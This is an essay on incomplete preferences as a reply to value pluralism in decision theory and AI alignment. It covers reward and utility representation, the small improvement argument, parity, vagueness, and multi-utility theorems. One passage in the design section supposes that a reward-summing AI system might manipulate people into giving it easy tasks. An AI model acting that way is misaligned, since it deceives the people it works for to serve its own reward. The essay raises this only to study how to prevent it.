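# Incomplete preferences as a reply to value pluralism

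## The pluralist objection to a single reward, and the reply from incomplete preferences

Value pluralism is the view that there are several basic values, such as liberty, equality and mercy, that do not reduce to one. Pluralists object to any theory that measures the worth of every outcome on a single numerical scale, on the grounds that no single number can represent values that have no common measure. Economists and decision theorists use such a scale, called utility, to describe rational choice, and engineers who train AI systems use a close relative called reward. One reply to the objection, which goes back at least to work by the economist Robert Aumann in 1962, gives up the single scale but keeps the underlying notion of preference. It allows a person to have preferences among many options and still, for some pairs, neither prefer one to the other nor regard them as equally good.

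### Preferences, utility and reward

A preference is an agent's comparison of two options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* treats it as subjective, so someone who says that Ana prefers the coast to the mountains is reporting her evaluation, not claiming that the coast is better. Theorists usually start from weak preference, written A ≽ B, which means that the agent takes A to be at least as good as B. The agent strictly prefers A to B when A ≽ B but not B ≽ A, and is indifferent between them when both hold.

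Two axioms turn a collection of such comparisons into a ranking. Completeness requires that for any two options A and B, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. Transitivity requires that if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A utility function u assigns a number to each option, and it represents an agent's preferences if u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) explains that, for a finite set of options, such a function exists if and only if the preferences are complete and transitive. The completeness requirement matters to pluralists, and it follows from the fact that, of any two real numbers, one is at least as large as the other. Whatever numbers u assigns to A and B, the agent must therefore weakly prefer one of them to the other.

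Giving both options the same number does not solve this problem, because equal numbers represent indifference. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) contrasts someone who would be equally satisfied with an apple or a banana with someone who has no preference at all, and gives justice and mercy as a possible example of the second case. An agent has a preference gap between two options when it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them, and the options are then unranked.

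So far the numbers only rank the options. To measure the distances between them, decision theorists ask about lotteries. Suppose a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We assign Amsterdam utility 0 and Cardiff utility 1, then find a lottery between those two cities that the traveller considers exactly as good as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that lottery gives a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, Bangkok has utility 3/4. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed in 1944 which conditions make this procedure work for every lottery. The agent's preferences over lotteries must be complete and transitive, and they must satisfy two further axioms. Independence requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportion, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Continuity requires that if A ≽ B ≽ C, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good as B.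 An agent who meets all four conditions always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

The theorem shows how political freedom and income can end up on a common scale even if nobody believes they come in the same units. If an agent ranks every lottery over outcomes that contain them, and the other axioms hold, the agent's preferences imply an exchange rate between the two.

The same requirements apply to scalar reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from a number it receives at each step and is trained to maximise the expected total. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's "reward hypothesis" holds that maximising such a total captures everything we mean by goals and purposes. To find out when the hypothesis holds, Bowling and colleagues treated a goal as a preference relation over probability distributions over histories (sequences of observations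 and actions). They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step can represent the goal if and only if the relation satisfies the four axioms above and a fifth, which governs how much a preference between two histories weakens when the same step precedes both. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) conclude in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* that, because completeness is one of these axioms, a reward function can encode only goals under which every pair of experiences is comparable.

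### The objection

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems act according to human values, and much of it relies on comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of outputs, and developers fit a reward function to their answers, then train the system further to produce outputs with higher reward. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) traces the practical problem for pluralists to these methods, since training and evaluation usually need labels, rankings or scores that make different values comparable.

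The fullest statement of the objection comes from Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*. They call the prevailing outlook "preferentist" and identify four theses in it:

- Human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, which a utility or reward function can represent.
- Rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI systems by that standard.
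- An AI system aligned with one person maximises the satisfaction of that person's preferences.
- An AI system aligned with several people maximises the satisfaction of their aggregate preferences.

They regard these as a cluster of views rather than a single theory, and find that most approaches to alignment assume at least two of them. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) still uses the term "preferentism" and treats it as the dominant technical paradigm.

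Zhi-Xuan and colleagues base their case against the first thesis partly on incommensurability. Two options are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good. Their example is someone who must either stay in a democratic country and face a severe risk of poverty or emigrate to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. They also argue that preference is the wrong basic notion in any case. The two arguments, set out as premises, run as follows.

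1. People evaluate options by several basic values that do not reduce to one.
2. For some pairs of options these values pull in different directions and people have no settled way of weighing them, so they neither prefer one option nor are indifferent.
3. A scalar reward or utility function gives every option a real number, and so ranks every pair or treats the two as equal.
4. Therefore no scalar reward or utility function represents such people's preferences exactly.
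5. A preference, whatever its form, puts one option above another and leaves out the reasons for doing so.
6. Those reasons belong to what people value, and without them nobody can tell which preferences people would endorse in a new situation.
7. Therefore preferences of any form are too thin to represent people's values.

Steps 1 to 4 concern what a number can express. Steps 5 to 7 would still hold even if everybody ranked every pair of options without hesitation. The two parts are easy to confuse because the same people usually argue for both, but an answer to one may not answer the other.

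The first part depends mainly on premise 2, which premise 1 does not imply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, pluralism alone does not entail incommensurability. One option may be at least as good as another by every relevant value and better by one, or the values may conflict but people may know quite well how to trade them off. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people readily weigh quality against cost or time against comfort when buying groceries, planning a trip or solving maths homework, and they regard a scalar reward as acceptable for a system confined to such a task. A sense of loss does not show that two options are incomparable. Someone who takes two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate gives up something that extra vanilla does not replace, but may still clearly prefer the vanilla. Incommensurability may not even require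 pluralism. John Stuart Mill, often read as recognising only one basic value, distinguished the quality of pleasures from their quantity, and that may be enough to make two pleasures incomparable.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) takes from Isaiah Berlin the claim that liberty, equality, mercy and other fundamental values have no common measure, and infers that no total ordering of outcomes exists. This inference is too quick, because a person can lack any general rate of exchange between liberty and equality and still be sure that a slightly fairer parking tax would not justify abolishing elections. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem supports a more careful version of the inference. If pluralists deny that there is any exact scale for outcomes but accept transitivity, independence and continuity, they must also accept that preferences between some lotteries are incomplete.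 These lotteries need not be among the choices that people actually face. To show that some of them are, pluralists need examples, and the best known are those in which a small improvement to one option does not make it preferable to the other.

### The reply

The reply keeps preference as the basic notion but drops completeness. The relation ≽ remains transitive, and where the options include lotteries, the main theories also keep independence and some form of continuity. For any two options, the agent may prefer the first, prefer the second, or be indifferent, as before, but may now also have a preference gap. This differs from giving one value absolute priority over another, which abandons continuity but still ranks every pair.

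Someone who replies in this way can accept steps 1 to 4, including that no scalar function will do, and look for a richer representation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recommend the same course for this part of the problem. They mention vector-valued rewards, which give each outcome a list of numbers, one for each objective. On the simplest reading, one outcome ranks above another only if it Pareto-dominates it, meaning that it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. They also mention interval-valued utilities, which give each option a range of numbers instead of a single number, so that overlapping ranges can leave a pair unranked. A third possibility is the conditional preference network, a partial ordering that a designer builds from statements such as "other things equal, if we travel in winter, I prefer the train". It leaves unranked any pairs that the statements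 do not settle.

None of this affects steps 5 to 7. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) defines preferentist models as those in which preferences obey only mathematical constraints such as transitivity and carry no information about their origin or justification. An incomplete ordering fits that definition as well as a complete one.

The reply has three uses, and evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. The first is to describe people. This use requires treating preferences as judgments about options, not simply as choices, because if preferring an option just means choosing it, a person's preferences are complete whenever they have to choose. Even among judgments, not every gap supports pluralism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes gaps that more knowledge or reflection would close in exactly one way from gaps that could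 close in several ways and gaps that cannot close at all. A diner who has not finished reading the menu has incomplete preferences, but this is not evidence for pluralism. Better evidence would be a person who, after long thought, still cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda.

The reply can also serve as a standard of rationality. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgments an agent makes without requiring a judgment about every pair of options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most decision theorists require preferences to be "coherently extendible" rather than complete, meaning that the gaps could be filled without violating transitivity or any other rational requirement. A pluralist can accept this, since a possible way of filling a gap need not be the correct way. Defenders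 of completeness answer that agents with gaps can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss. Whether they can depends on how such agents choose over time.

Designers of AI systems have a third use for incomplete preferences. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give two reasons for building gaps into a system's preferences. The first is faithfulness to users, since a system with a complete ranking of careers might steer its user towards one of them before the user had formed any preference. The second is safety. A system that adds up reward across all its tasks has an incentive to manipulate people into giving it easy ones, and gaps between different schedules of tasks might remove that incentive. They do not claim that safe systems need such gaps, and they concede that it is unclear how to engineer them at scale. The safety argument does not depend on pluralism, because a designer could want these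 gaps even if users' own preferences were complete. Nor do users with incomplete preferences always need a system that shares their gaps, since a bounded tool with complete preferences may serve them well.

### Four tests

Dropping the completeness axiom is easy, but it is harder to tell whether the remaining axioms give pluralists and designers what they need. The later sections test the reply in four ways.

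The reply from incomplete preferences must express the comparisons that pluralists describe. A preference gap means only that a person neither prefers one option nor is indifferent between them, and pluralists often want to add something positive. Some call two options incomparable, meaning that no positive value relation holds between them. The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that other pairs stand in a fourth relation, parity, in which the options are comparable but neither is better and they are not equal. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. If an incomplete ordering represents both incomparability and parity as the same gap, it loses a distinction that some pluralists consider central. The reply must also connect preferences to values, since a person may prefer one of two incommensurable careers, or have no preference between two careers when one is in fact better.

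Incomplete preferences must still guide choice. If a justified choice has to be at least as good as every alternative, unranked options leave the agent with no justified choice. The economist Amartya Sen proposed a weaker standard, on which an agent may choose any maximal option, meaning one to which no other available option is preferred. Spizzirri objects that this only postpones the problem, because a system that acts must still pick one option from the set, and it can do so only by an implicit weighting, by arbitrary tie-breaking or by asking a human every time. This objection works only if an arbitrary pick among maximal options is a failure, and on Sen's standard it is not. The objection has more force when the maximal set is large, because permission to choose any option in it then gives little guidance. The set can easily be large when there are many objectives and few options beat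 others on all of them.

It must also be possible to learn an incomplete ordering from human judgments. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) regards current alignment procedures as flawed from the start because standard preference data make people pick one of two options. The usual statistical model makes the probability of a choice proportional to exp(βU), where U is the option's expected utility and β measures how reliably people choose the better option. Under this model, a person should pick each of two equally good options about half the time. A person who cannot rank two options and picks at random may do the same, so the model will treat both pairs as ties. Letting people report that they are undecided may remedy this. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) found in simulations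 that such reports can considerably reduce the number of questions needed to learn a person's priorities.

The last test, from steps 5 to 7, is that the reply must preserve what pluralists hold about reasons, or its defenders must admit that it was never meant to. Edelman and colleagues describe two communities that disagree about free speech. One values it because it helps people find the truth and govern themselves, while the other would limit harmful speech to protect dignity and safety. A pair of preference orderings records that the first community ranks free speech above content moderation and that the second does the reverse. Dropping completeness allows for a third community that has no ranking of the two, but a reader couldn't tell from its ordering whether its members were torn between the two arguments or had never heard either.

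## Incommensurability, parity, vagueness and ignorance

The pluralist objection requires that some options be incommensurable, but neither pluralism nor the claim that values have no common measure guarantees this. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, calls values "incommensurable" when no single unit can measure them, and points out that people can still rank options without such a unit.

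The case for gaps therefore rests on examples, and most of the literature discusses one that the philosopher Joseph Raz published in 1986. A person could succeed either as a lawyer or as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better than the other. If the two were equally good, a slightly better legal career would be better than the musical one, but it does not seem to be. Philosophers disagree about whether this appearance is correct and, if it is, about what relation holds between the two careers.

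### The small improvement argument

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, called this reasoning the small improvement argument and gave it a general form. Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with a salary $1,000 higher.

- P1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
- P2. A+ is better than A.
- P3. A+ is not better than B.
- Conclusion. A is not better than B, not worse than B, and not equally good.

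P1 directly rules out two of the three relations. To rule out the third, equality, suppose A and B were equally good. Then anything better than A would also be better than B, so by P2 the improved legal career would be better than the musical one, which contradicts P3.

All these comparisons must concern the same thing, here goodness as a career. Two critics suggested to Chang that the extra $1,000 improves A only as a legal career, not as a career in general. She replies that the argument works just as well within law, if we compare a job in public interest law, the same job at a slightly higher salary, and a job in corporate law.

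The argument was originally about preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Leonard Savage hinted at it in 1954, Duncan Luce published a version in 1958 that he credited to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. In this version, a person prefers A+ to A but has preference gaps between A and B and between A+ and B. Any representation of incomplete preferences has to reproduce this pattern. A single utility function cannot, because if u(A) = u(B) and u(A+) > u(A), then u(A+) > u(B).

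### Ignorance

The philosophers Regan and Forrester think the example shows only our ignorance, and that one of the three standard relations holds between the careers even if nobody can tell which. In that case, P1 is false if one career is better, and P3 is false if the two are exactly equal. The premises seem true because very different things are hard to compare, and we easily mistake uncertainty about which career is better for a discovery that neither is.

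Chang considers this a powerful objection and thinks that earlier defenders of incomparability had not answered it properly. She begins with a case in which ignorance is hard to believe. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea and judges that neither tastes better to her. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first cup of tea, but not better than the coffee. She has tried both drinks and is the authority on which tastes better to her, so it is difficult to say what fact she is missing. (Jeff McMahan objected that the memory of the coffee may fade before one finishes the tea. Chang suggests comparing two dresses in plain view instead.)

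The tea case is good evidence that, for some pairs, neither item is better even after one is slightly improved. But people have no such authority over which career is better or which distribution is more just, and these are the kinds of comparison pluralists mostly care about. For these, Chang describes an appointments committee comparing the philosophical talent shown in two candidates' writings. The members read everything, discuss it at length, consult opinion around the world, and conclude that neither candidate has shown more talent. In her view they have positive evidence that neither is better, not merely a lack of evidence that one is. She adds that anyone who thinks such committees are wrong must explain why careful people make the same mistake so regularly. This reply is weaker than the one about tea, because if one candidate were better by less than the committee could detect,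 its members might well have the same experience and reach the same verdict.

Her last reply does not depend on judgments about particular cases. A legal career could pay so badly that it is worse than the musical one, and adding a dollar at a time would eventually make it better. Chang finds it plausible that one dollar can never turn a career from worse to better than something so different from it. If so, at some salary the legal career must be neither worse nor better than the musical one. It cannot be equally good either, because then fifty cents less would make it worse and fifty cents more would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would turn it from worse to better after all. Someone who believes in a complete ranking will deny Chang's premise and hold that at some salary a dollar does make the difference, although nobody can say which. That sounds odd, but people say something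 equally odd about baldness, that a single hair separates the bald from the rest, and the vagueness account builds on this resemblance.

### Incomparability, parity and rough equality

Raz and Chang both accept the premises and the conclusion. Raz takes them to show that the two careers are incomparable, but Chang denies that incomparability follows. It follows only if "better", "worse" and "equally good" are the only ways two things can compare, an assumption she calls the Trichotomy Thesis.

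Chang argues by analogy that this is more than a quarrel about a word, even though one could define "incomparable" to mean that none of the three relations holds. If people recognised only "better" and "worse", they would call two equally good things incomparable, and we would think that they had overlooked a relation, not that they used the word in their own way. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang defines two items as incomparable if it is false that any "positive, basic, binary" value relation holds between them in the respect that matters. This definition leaves open how many such relations there are. A positive relation describes how two things compare ("better than") and not merely how they fail to compare ("not better than"). A basic relation belongs to a set that covers all the ways in which two things can compare, and a binary relation links exactly two things.

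To show that a fourth relation exists, Chang needs a pair that escapes the three standard relations and yet is comparable. She offers Mozart and Michelangelo, compared for creativity, and argues in a chain. Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, sets out the steps in roughly this way:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative.
2. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, an imaginary and very bad sculptor, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
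3. A series of possible sculptors leads from Talentlessi up to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next only slightly and in only one respect of creativity.
4. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
5. So, after enough steps, Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

If Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, but none of the three standard relations holds between them, then some other positive relation must hold, which Chang calls parity.

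Nearly all the criticism concerns step 4, which closely resembles the crucial step in a sorites, the ancient puzzle about heaps. A person with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so apparently a person with a million pounds is not rich. That argument fails because "rich" is vague. Chang saw the resemblance and argued that cases such as Mozart and Michelangelo are not borderline cases of "more creative". Elson grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that Michelangelo could be definitely incomparable with Mozart while the boundary of the incomparable region is vague, just as millionaires are definitely rich although the boundary of "rich" is vague. Step 4 would then fail, even though it would seem convincing, as sorites steps always do.

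Chang might reply that the edge is sharp, so that one small change in one sculptor does turn comparability into incomparability. Step 4 simply denies that this can happen. It begs the question, because someone who already believes that the two artists are incomparable has no reason to accept it. The step also implies that almost nothing is incomparable with anything else, since almost anything can get gradually worse until it is plainly worse than a given rival.

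Elson claims only that the chaining argument cannot establish parity, not that parity is unreal, and this seems right. That leaves the intuition that one can say something positive about how Mozart and Michelangelo compare. Chang herself describes the chaining argument as half of a case for parity, and says the other half must explain what parity is.

James Griffin and Derek Parfit had earlier proposed a similar idea, rough equality. In Parfit's example, two poets and a novelist compete for a literary prize. The novelist is neither better nor worse than the first poet, and the second poet is slightly better than the first. The second poet need not also be better than the novelist, because comparisons between poets and novelists are inherently rough. Parfit later used the term "imprecision" and insisted that it comes neither from vague concepts nor from ignorance, so the comparison would remain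 imprecise even to someone who knew everything about the case.

It is not easy to say how rough equality differs from parity. Chang reads Parfit as keeping the three standard relations and giving each a precise and a rough version, which makes six relations but only three kinds. Parity is a fourth kind and has nothing essentially rough about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Parfit's notion as too elusive to settle the matter, and Griffin's is no easier to place, since some authors count him among the defenders of vagueness. For representing preferences, the important point is that rough equality, like parity, still holds when one option is slightly improved and is supposed to be a positive relation.

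### Vagueness and the collapsing principle

John Broome, Henrik Andersson and Elson prefer to explain such cases without any new relation. They hold that "better than" is vague, as most words are, and that the two careers are a borderline case. Elson describes one way this could happen. Creativity has several aspects, and there is more than one acceptable way to weigh them. Mozart is more creative than Michelangelo on some acceptable weightings, less creative on others, and may be equally creative on a few. It is then definite that one of the three relations holds, but indeterminate which.

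This explains Raz's example. The extra $1,000 makes the legal career better on every acceptable weighting that gives any weight to salary, but the weightings that strongly favour music still favour it. P1 and P3 are therefore not definitely true, though it is easy to see why people accept them. Defenders also point out that the account is parsimonious, since everyone has to accept that vagueness exists anyway.

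Broome's 1997 argument for it is more ambitious, because he tries to show that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability. If we line up legal careers from worst to best and compare each with one musical career, those at the bottom are worse than the musical career, those at the top are better, and the hard cases lie in between. If the hard cases are incommensurable with the musical career, presumably no exact salary marks the point where they stop and the better careers begin. So some legal career near the top of the hard cases will be borderline, meaning that it is false that the musical career is better but indeterminate whether the legal career is better.

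Here Broome applies his collapsing principle: if it is false that y is better than x, and not false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The borderline career is therefore better than the musical one, so it is not borderline. The same reasoning applies to every borderline case, so a zone of incommensurability would need perfectly sharp edges. Broome finds this incredible and concludes that the middle zone contains only vagueness. The principle does not apply there, because it is not false of either career that it is better.

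Broome's argument depends on the principle, which has counterexamples. In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) share Broome's conclusion but reject his argument for it. They imagine workers soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, at a moment when it is indeterminate whether the crown is yet part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is not definitely false that the statue is heavier than the original bronze. By the principle, the statue is heavier. But the statue is certainly not heavier than the original bronze and the crown together, and it is not definitely false that these are heavier than the statue. By the principle again, they are heavier. It follows that the statue includes some of the crown but not all of it, which nobody believes.

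Erik Carlson, Johan Gustafsson and Elson have published other counterexamples, while Andersson and others have defended versions of the principle. If the principle is rejected, vagueness and incommensurability can coexist, as Raz always thought they did. Broome's argument then gives no reason to prefer the vagueness account, and its defenders have to appeal to its simplicity and how well it fits the cases.

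Chang denies that hard cases of comparison are cases of vagueness. If a man is borderline bald, we may call him bald or not as we please, and there is nothing further to find out. But after we have listed the acceptable ways of weighing two careers, it still seems a real question which is better, and people who give different answers seem to disagree about something. Dorr and colleagues answer with a long sequence of careers that runs from careers that are not good to careers that are, each incommensurable with its neighbours according to Chang's way of judging. For each pair of neighbours, we would be reluctant to say that one is a good career and the other is not. If we refuse every time, we must conclude that the last career is no more a good one than the first. This is a sorites about the word "good", yet disagreements over which careers are good seem as substantive as disagreements over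 which are better. So Chang's test does not seem to separate vagueness from parity, although this does not show that every hard case is vague.

### The case for universal comparability

Dorr and colleagues have their own argument against gaps, which would apply to "funny", "healthy" and "tidy" as much as to "good". They argue that the logic of comparative expressions includes a principle they call Comparability. It says that, for any adjective F, if each of two things is at least as F as itself, then one of them is at least as F as the other. The "if" condition excludes nonsense such as comparing the height of a number with that of a tower.

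Some of their evidence comes from everyday inferences. "Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, so Kyle's paper is better than Taylor's" sounds valid, whatever the two papers are like. If the papers were incommensurable, the premise would be true and the conclusion false. An opponent might answer that anyone who says "isn't as good as" assumes that the papers are comparable, just as anyone who mentions Ryan's Ferrari assumes that Ryan has one. But speakers normally still make assumptions of this kind when they put the phrase in an "if" clause, and that does not seem to happen here. A teacher who says "even if Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's, she will only get an A−" does not seem to assume that the papers are comparable.

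The inference is less appealing when the premise is "it is not the case that Taylor's paper is as good as Kyle's". Dorr and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that people may hear this premise as declining to assert something rather than denying it. That is possible, but the inference sounds worst when the negation is most explicit, which is awkward for their view.

A second argument uses Strong Monotonicity, the principle that if x is good and y is not, then x is better than y. Take two clarinet careers that differ by $10 a year, and suppose that the better-paid one just qualifies as good and the other does not. By the reasoning behind the small improvement argument, some legal career should be incommensurable with both. But if that legal career is good, it is better than the worse-paid clarinet career, and if it is not good, it is worse than the better-paid one. Either way, it is not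 incommensurable with both. Those who believe in incommensurability must therefore either reject the principle or hold that a good career is never incommensurable with one that is not good, which looks arbitrary. This restriction is harder to defend because the same argument applies to "very good" and "extremely good".

Rejecting the principle is more promising. Gustafsson rejects it for "good" because it conflicts with incomparability, and Carlson and Risberg (2025), in *In defense of value incomparability*, also defend incomparability against the arguments from Strong Monotonicity. The principle might fail if, for example, a career is good when it is better than some benchmark. A legal career could be incommensurable both with the benchmark and with a clarinet career slightly better than the benchmark. The clarinet career would then be good and the legal career would not, although neither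 would be better than the other. This is coherent, but it does not explain why "a good career is better than one that isn't good" sounds like a truism, and Dorr and colleagues are right that their opponents need to explain this.

They also try to explain why the small improvement argument has persuaded so many people. In their view, "neither is better, and they are not equal" resembles "he isn't bald, but he isn't not bald either", which people say about borderline cases without meaning it literally. They explain the appeal of P1 and P3 in the same way. No single premise is definitely false, although the conjunction of all three is. They add that the argument implies that much ordinary talk is mistaken. When the chair of a hiring committee says that two candidates have equally good CVs, it would be pedantic to object that one CV would then have been better than the other if the candidate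 had taught one more class.

If Comparability holds for "better", no two options are incommensurable. If it also holds for preference, the pluralist objection loses its main premise, that people's preferences have gaps. There would then be no reason to think that a scalar function must misrepresent those preferences, and the reply from incomplete preferences would be unnecessary. The only remaining complaint would be that preferences leave out reasons. Extending Comparability to preference is not far-fetched, because the principle covers verbs such as "like" and "admire", and one might think that to prefer something is to want it more. In a 2021 companion paper, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl take Comparability for granted and defend some of its more controversial consequences.

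But the argument concerns what ordinary comparatives mean, and theorists are free to define other relations. Dorr and colleagues accept that many pairs of propositions are unranked when logicians use "at least as strong as" to mean "entails". They say the same about "at least as edifying and entertaining as", which behaves much like Pareto dominance. If one book is more edifying and another more entertaining, neither is at least as edifying and entertaining as the other. A pluralist could similarly define a relation that holds when one option is better on every acceptable weighting. That relation leaves some pairs unranked whatever "better" means in English. However, the pluralist would have to explain why it should matter to people making choices, and could no longer rely on the plain statement that neither option is better.

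The table compares the five accounts on Raz's two careers, assuming that neither seems better and that $1,000 more for the lawyer does not change this.

| Account | Defenders | Relation between the two careers | Verdict on the small improvement argument | Would full information close the gap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomparability | Raz | No positive relation | Sound, and the careers are incomparable | No |
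| Parity | Chang | On a par, a fourth positive relation | Sound, but incomparability does not follow | No |
| Rough equality | Griffin, Parfit | Roughly but not precisely equal | Sound, but incomparability does not follow | No |
| Vagueness | Broome, Andersson, Elson, Dorr and colleagues | Better, worse or equal, but indeterminate which | P1 and P3 are not definitely true | No, because the indeterminacy does not come from missing facts |
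| Ignorance | Regan, Forrester | Better, worse or equal, but we do not know which | P1 or P3 is false | Yes |

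## Incomplete preferences as sets of utilities or sets of probabilities

If people's preferences have gaps, a single utility function can't represent them. Economists have mainly replaced it with either a set of utility functions or a single utility function combined with a set of probabilities. Under either approach, a person prefers one option to another only if it ranks higher under every member of the set. Both approaches reproduce the pattern in the small improvement argument, but only sets of utility functions can model conflicting values.

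### Law and music with a range of weights

A student choosing between Raz's two careers cares about two values, financial security and artistic expression. Law scores (10, 0) on these values and music scores (0, 10). She thinks security deserves between 40% and 60% of the weight, and no figure in that range seems more correct to her than any other. If w is the weight on security, a career with scores (a, b) is worth wa + (1 − w)b. She prefers one career to another when it is worth at least as much at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6 and worth more at some of them.

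| Career | Scores | Worth at w = 0.4 | Worth at w = 0.6 | Compared with music |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music | (0, 10) | 6 | 4 | – |
| Law | (10, 0) | 4 | 6 | Unranked |
| Law, slightly better paid | (10.5, 0) | 4.2 | 6.3 | Unranked |
| Law, much better paid | (16, 0) | 6.4 | 9.6 | She prefers law |

The difference in worth between the two careers changes at a constant rate as w changes, so we need to check only the two ends of the range. Music leads law by 6 to 4 at one end and trails by 4 to 6 at the other, which leaves them unranked. Raising law's score to 10.5 makes it better than the original legal career at every weight, yet music still leads by 6 to 4.2 when w = 0.4. The student therefore prefers the improved legal career to the original one but has no preference between music and either legal career, as in the small improvement argument.

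A large enough improvement in the legal career does make the student prefer it to music. The weight least favourable to law is 0.4, where a legal career with score x is worth 0.4x and music is worth 6. If x is above 15, law is worth more at every weight, so she prefers it. At exactly 15, the careers tie at w = 0.4 and law is worth more at every other weight. This counts as a preference under the student's rule, but some theories require law to be worth more at every weight. She prefers music if law's score is 6⅔ or lower. Legal careers with scores between 6⅔ and 15 are unranked against music, although she can rank them against each other.

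In this example, gaps also differ from indifference. Suppose a lottery is worth its average score. A coin toss between law and music is then worth 5 at every weight, and so is a career with scores (5, 5). The student is therefore indifferent between them, and even a slight improvement to either would make her prefer it.

### Aumann's single utility function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern called the completeness axiom "very dubious". Aumann (1962), in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, was the first to work out systematically what remains of their theory without it. He thought all the axioms of expected utility described people inaccurately, but he found only completeness hard to accept even as a standard of rationality.

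Aumann kept transitivity, independence and a weak form of continuity. He showed that, when there are finitely many outcomes, there is a utility function u such that u(A) > u(B) if the agent prefers A to B, and u(A) = u(B) if the agent is indifferent between them. As in the standard theory, the utility of a lottery is the expected utility of its outcomes. But these implications do not hold in reverse, so u(A) > u(B) does not imply that the agent prefers A to B.

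In the student's case, we get such a function by fixing w at 0.5. Law and music are then both worth 5, and the slightly better-paid legal career is worth 5.25. Whenever she prefers one option to another, the one she prefers has the higher value. But law and music have equal values, as if she were indifferent, and the better-paid legal career has a higher value than music, although she has no preference there either. Fixing w at 0.45 would fit her preferences just as well, but music would then be worth 5.5 and law 4.5. So if u(A) > u(B), we can conclude only that she prefers A or that the two are unranked. A function of Aumann's kind therefore does not fully characterise an incomplete ordering, as *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom* (McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas, 2021) points out.

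A utility function u that gives preferred options higher numbers may still be good enough for making choices, because an agent that maximises u will never pick an option when it prefers another available one. A scalar reward can therefore produce behaviour that fits all of a person's preferences while misdescribing them. That weakens the pluralist objection for a system that only has to act, but not for one that has to tell its user how two careers compare.

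Aumann (1964) revised some of the other results in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* in a correction with the same title. He reported that Theorem B was false as stated. It holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference ordering, or under a stronger continuity assumption. Theorem C needed a corresponding change. The Econometric Society's *Online Comments* also list a second corrigendum, from 2019, which fixes a minor error.

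### The multi-utility theorem

We can recover the missing information by keeping all the utility functions that the student's weights allow, instead of choosing one. *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok, 2001; journal version 2004) shows when this is possible. Its theorem uses three axioms and is easiest to state for lotteries over finitely many outcomes, a case that Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells had also treated in 1998.

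- **Preorder.** Every lottery is at least as good as itself, and ≽ is transitive.
- **Independence.** As in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, mixing two lotteries with the same third one never changes how they compare.
- **Continuity.** If lotteries p₁, p₂, … approach p, lotteries q₁, q₂, … approach q, and pₙ ≽ qₙ at every step, then p ≽ q.

A preference relation satisfies these axioms if and only if there is a set U of utility functions such that, for all lotteries p and q,

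p ≽ q if and only if Σ p(x)u(x) ≥ Σ q(x)u(x) for every u in U,

where each sum runs over the outcomes x. This is a multi-utility representation. The agent strictly prefers p when every function gives p at least as high an expected utility as q and at least one gives it a higher one. Two lotteries are unranked when some function favours p and another favours q. As Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2014), in *Harsanyi’s aggregation theorem with incomplete preferences*, note, preferences that satisfy the axioms are complete exactly when a single function is enough.

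The proof is geometric. Independence implies that the preference between p and q depends only on the difference p − q, which lists how much more or less probable each outcome is under p. A difference is acceptable to the agent if p ≽ q. Adding two acceptable differences, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another acceptable difference, so they form a convex cone, and continuity ensures that the cone includes its boundary. Any such cone is an intersection of half-spaces. Each half-space contains the changes in probability that do not lower the expected value of some utility function u, and these functions make up U. If preferences are complete, and the agent is not indifferent between everything, the cone is a single half-space.

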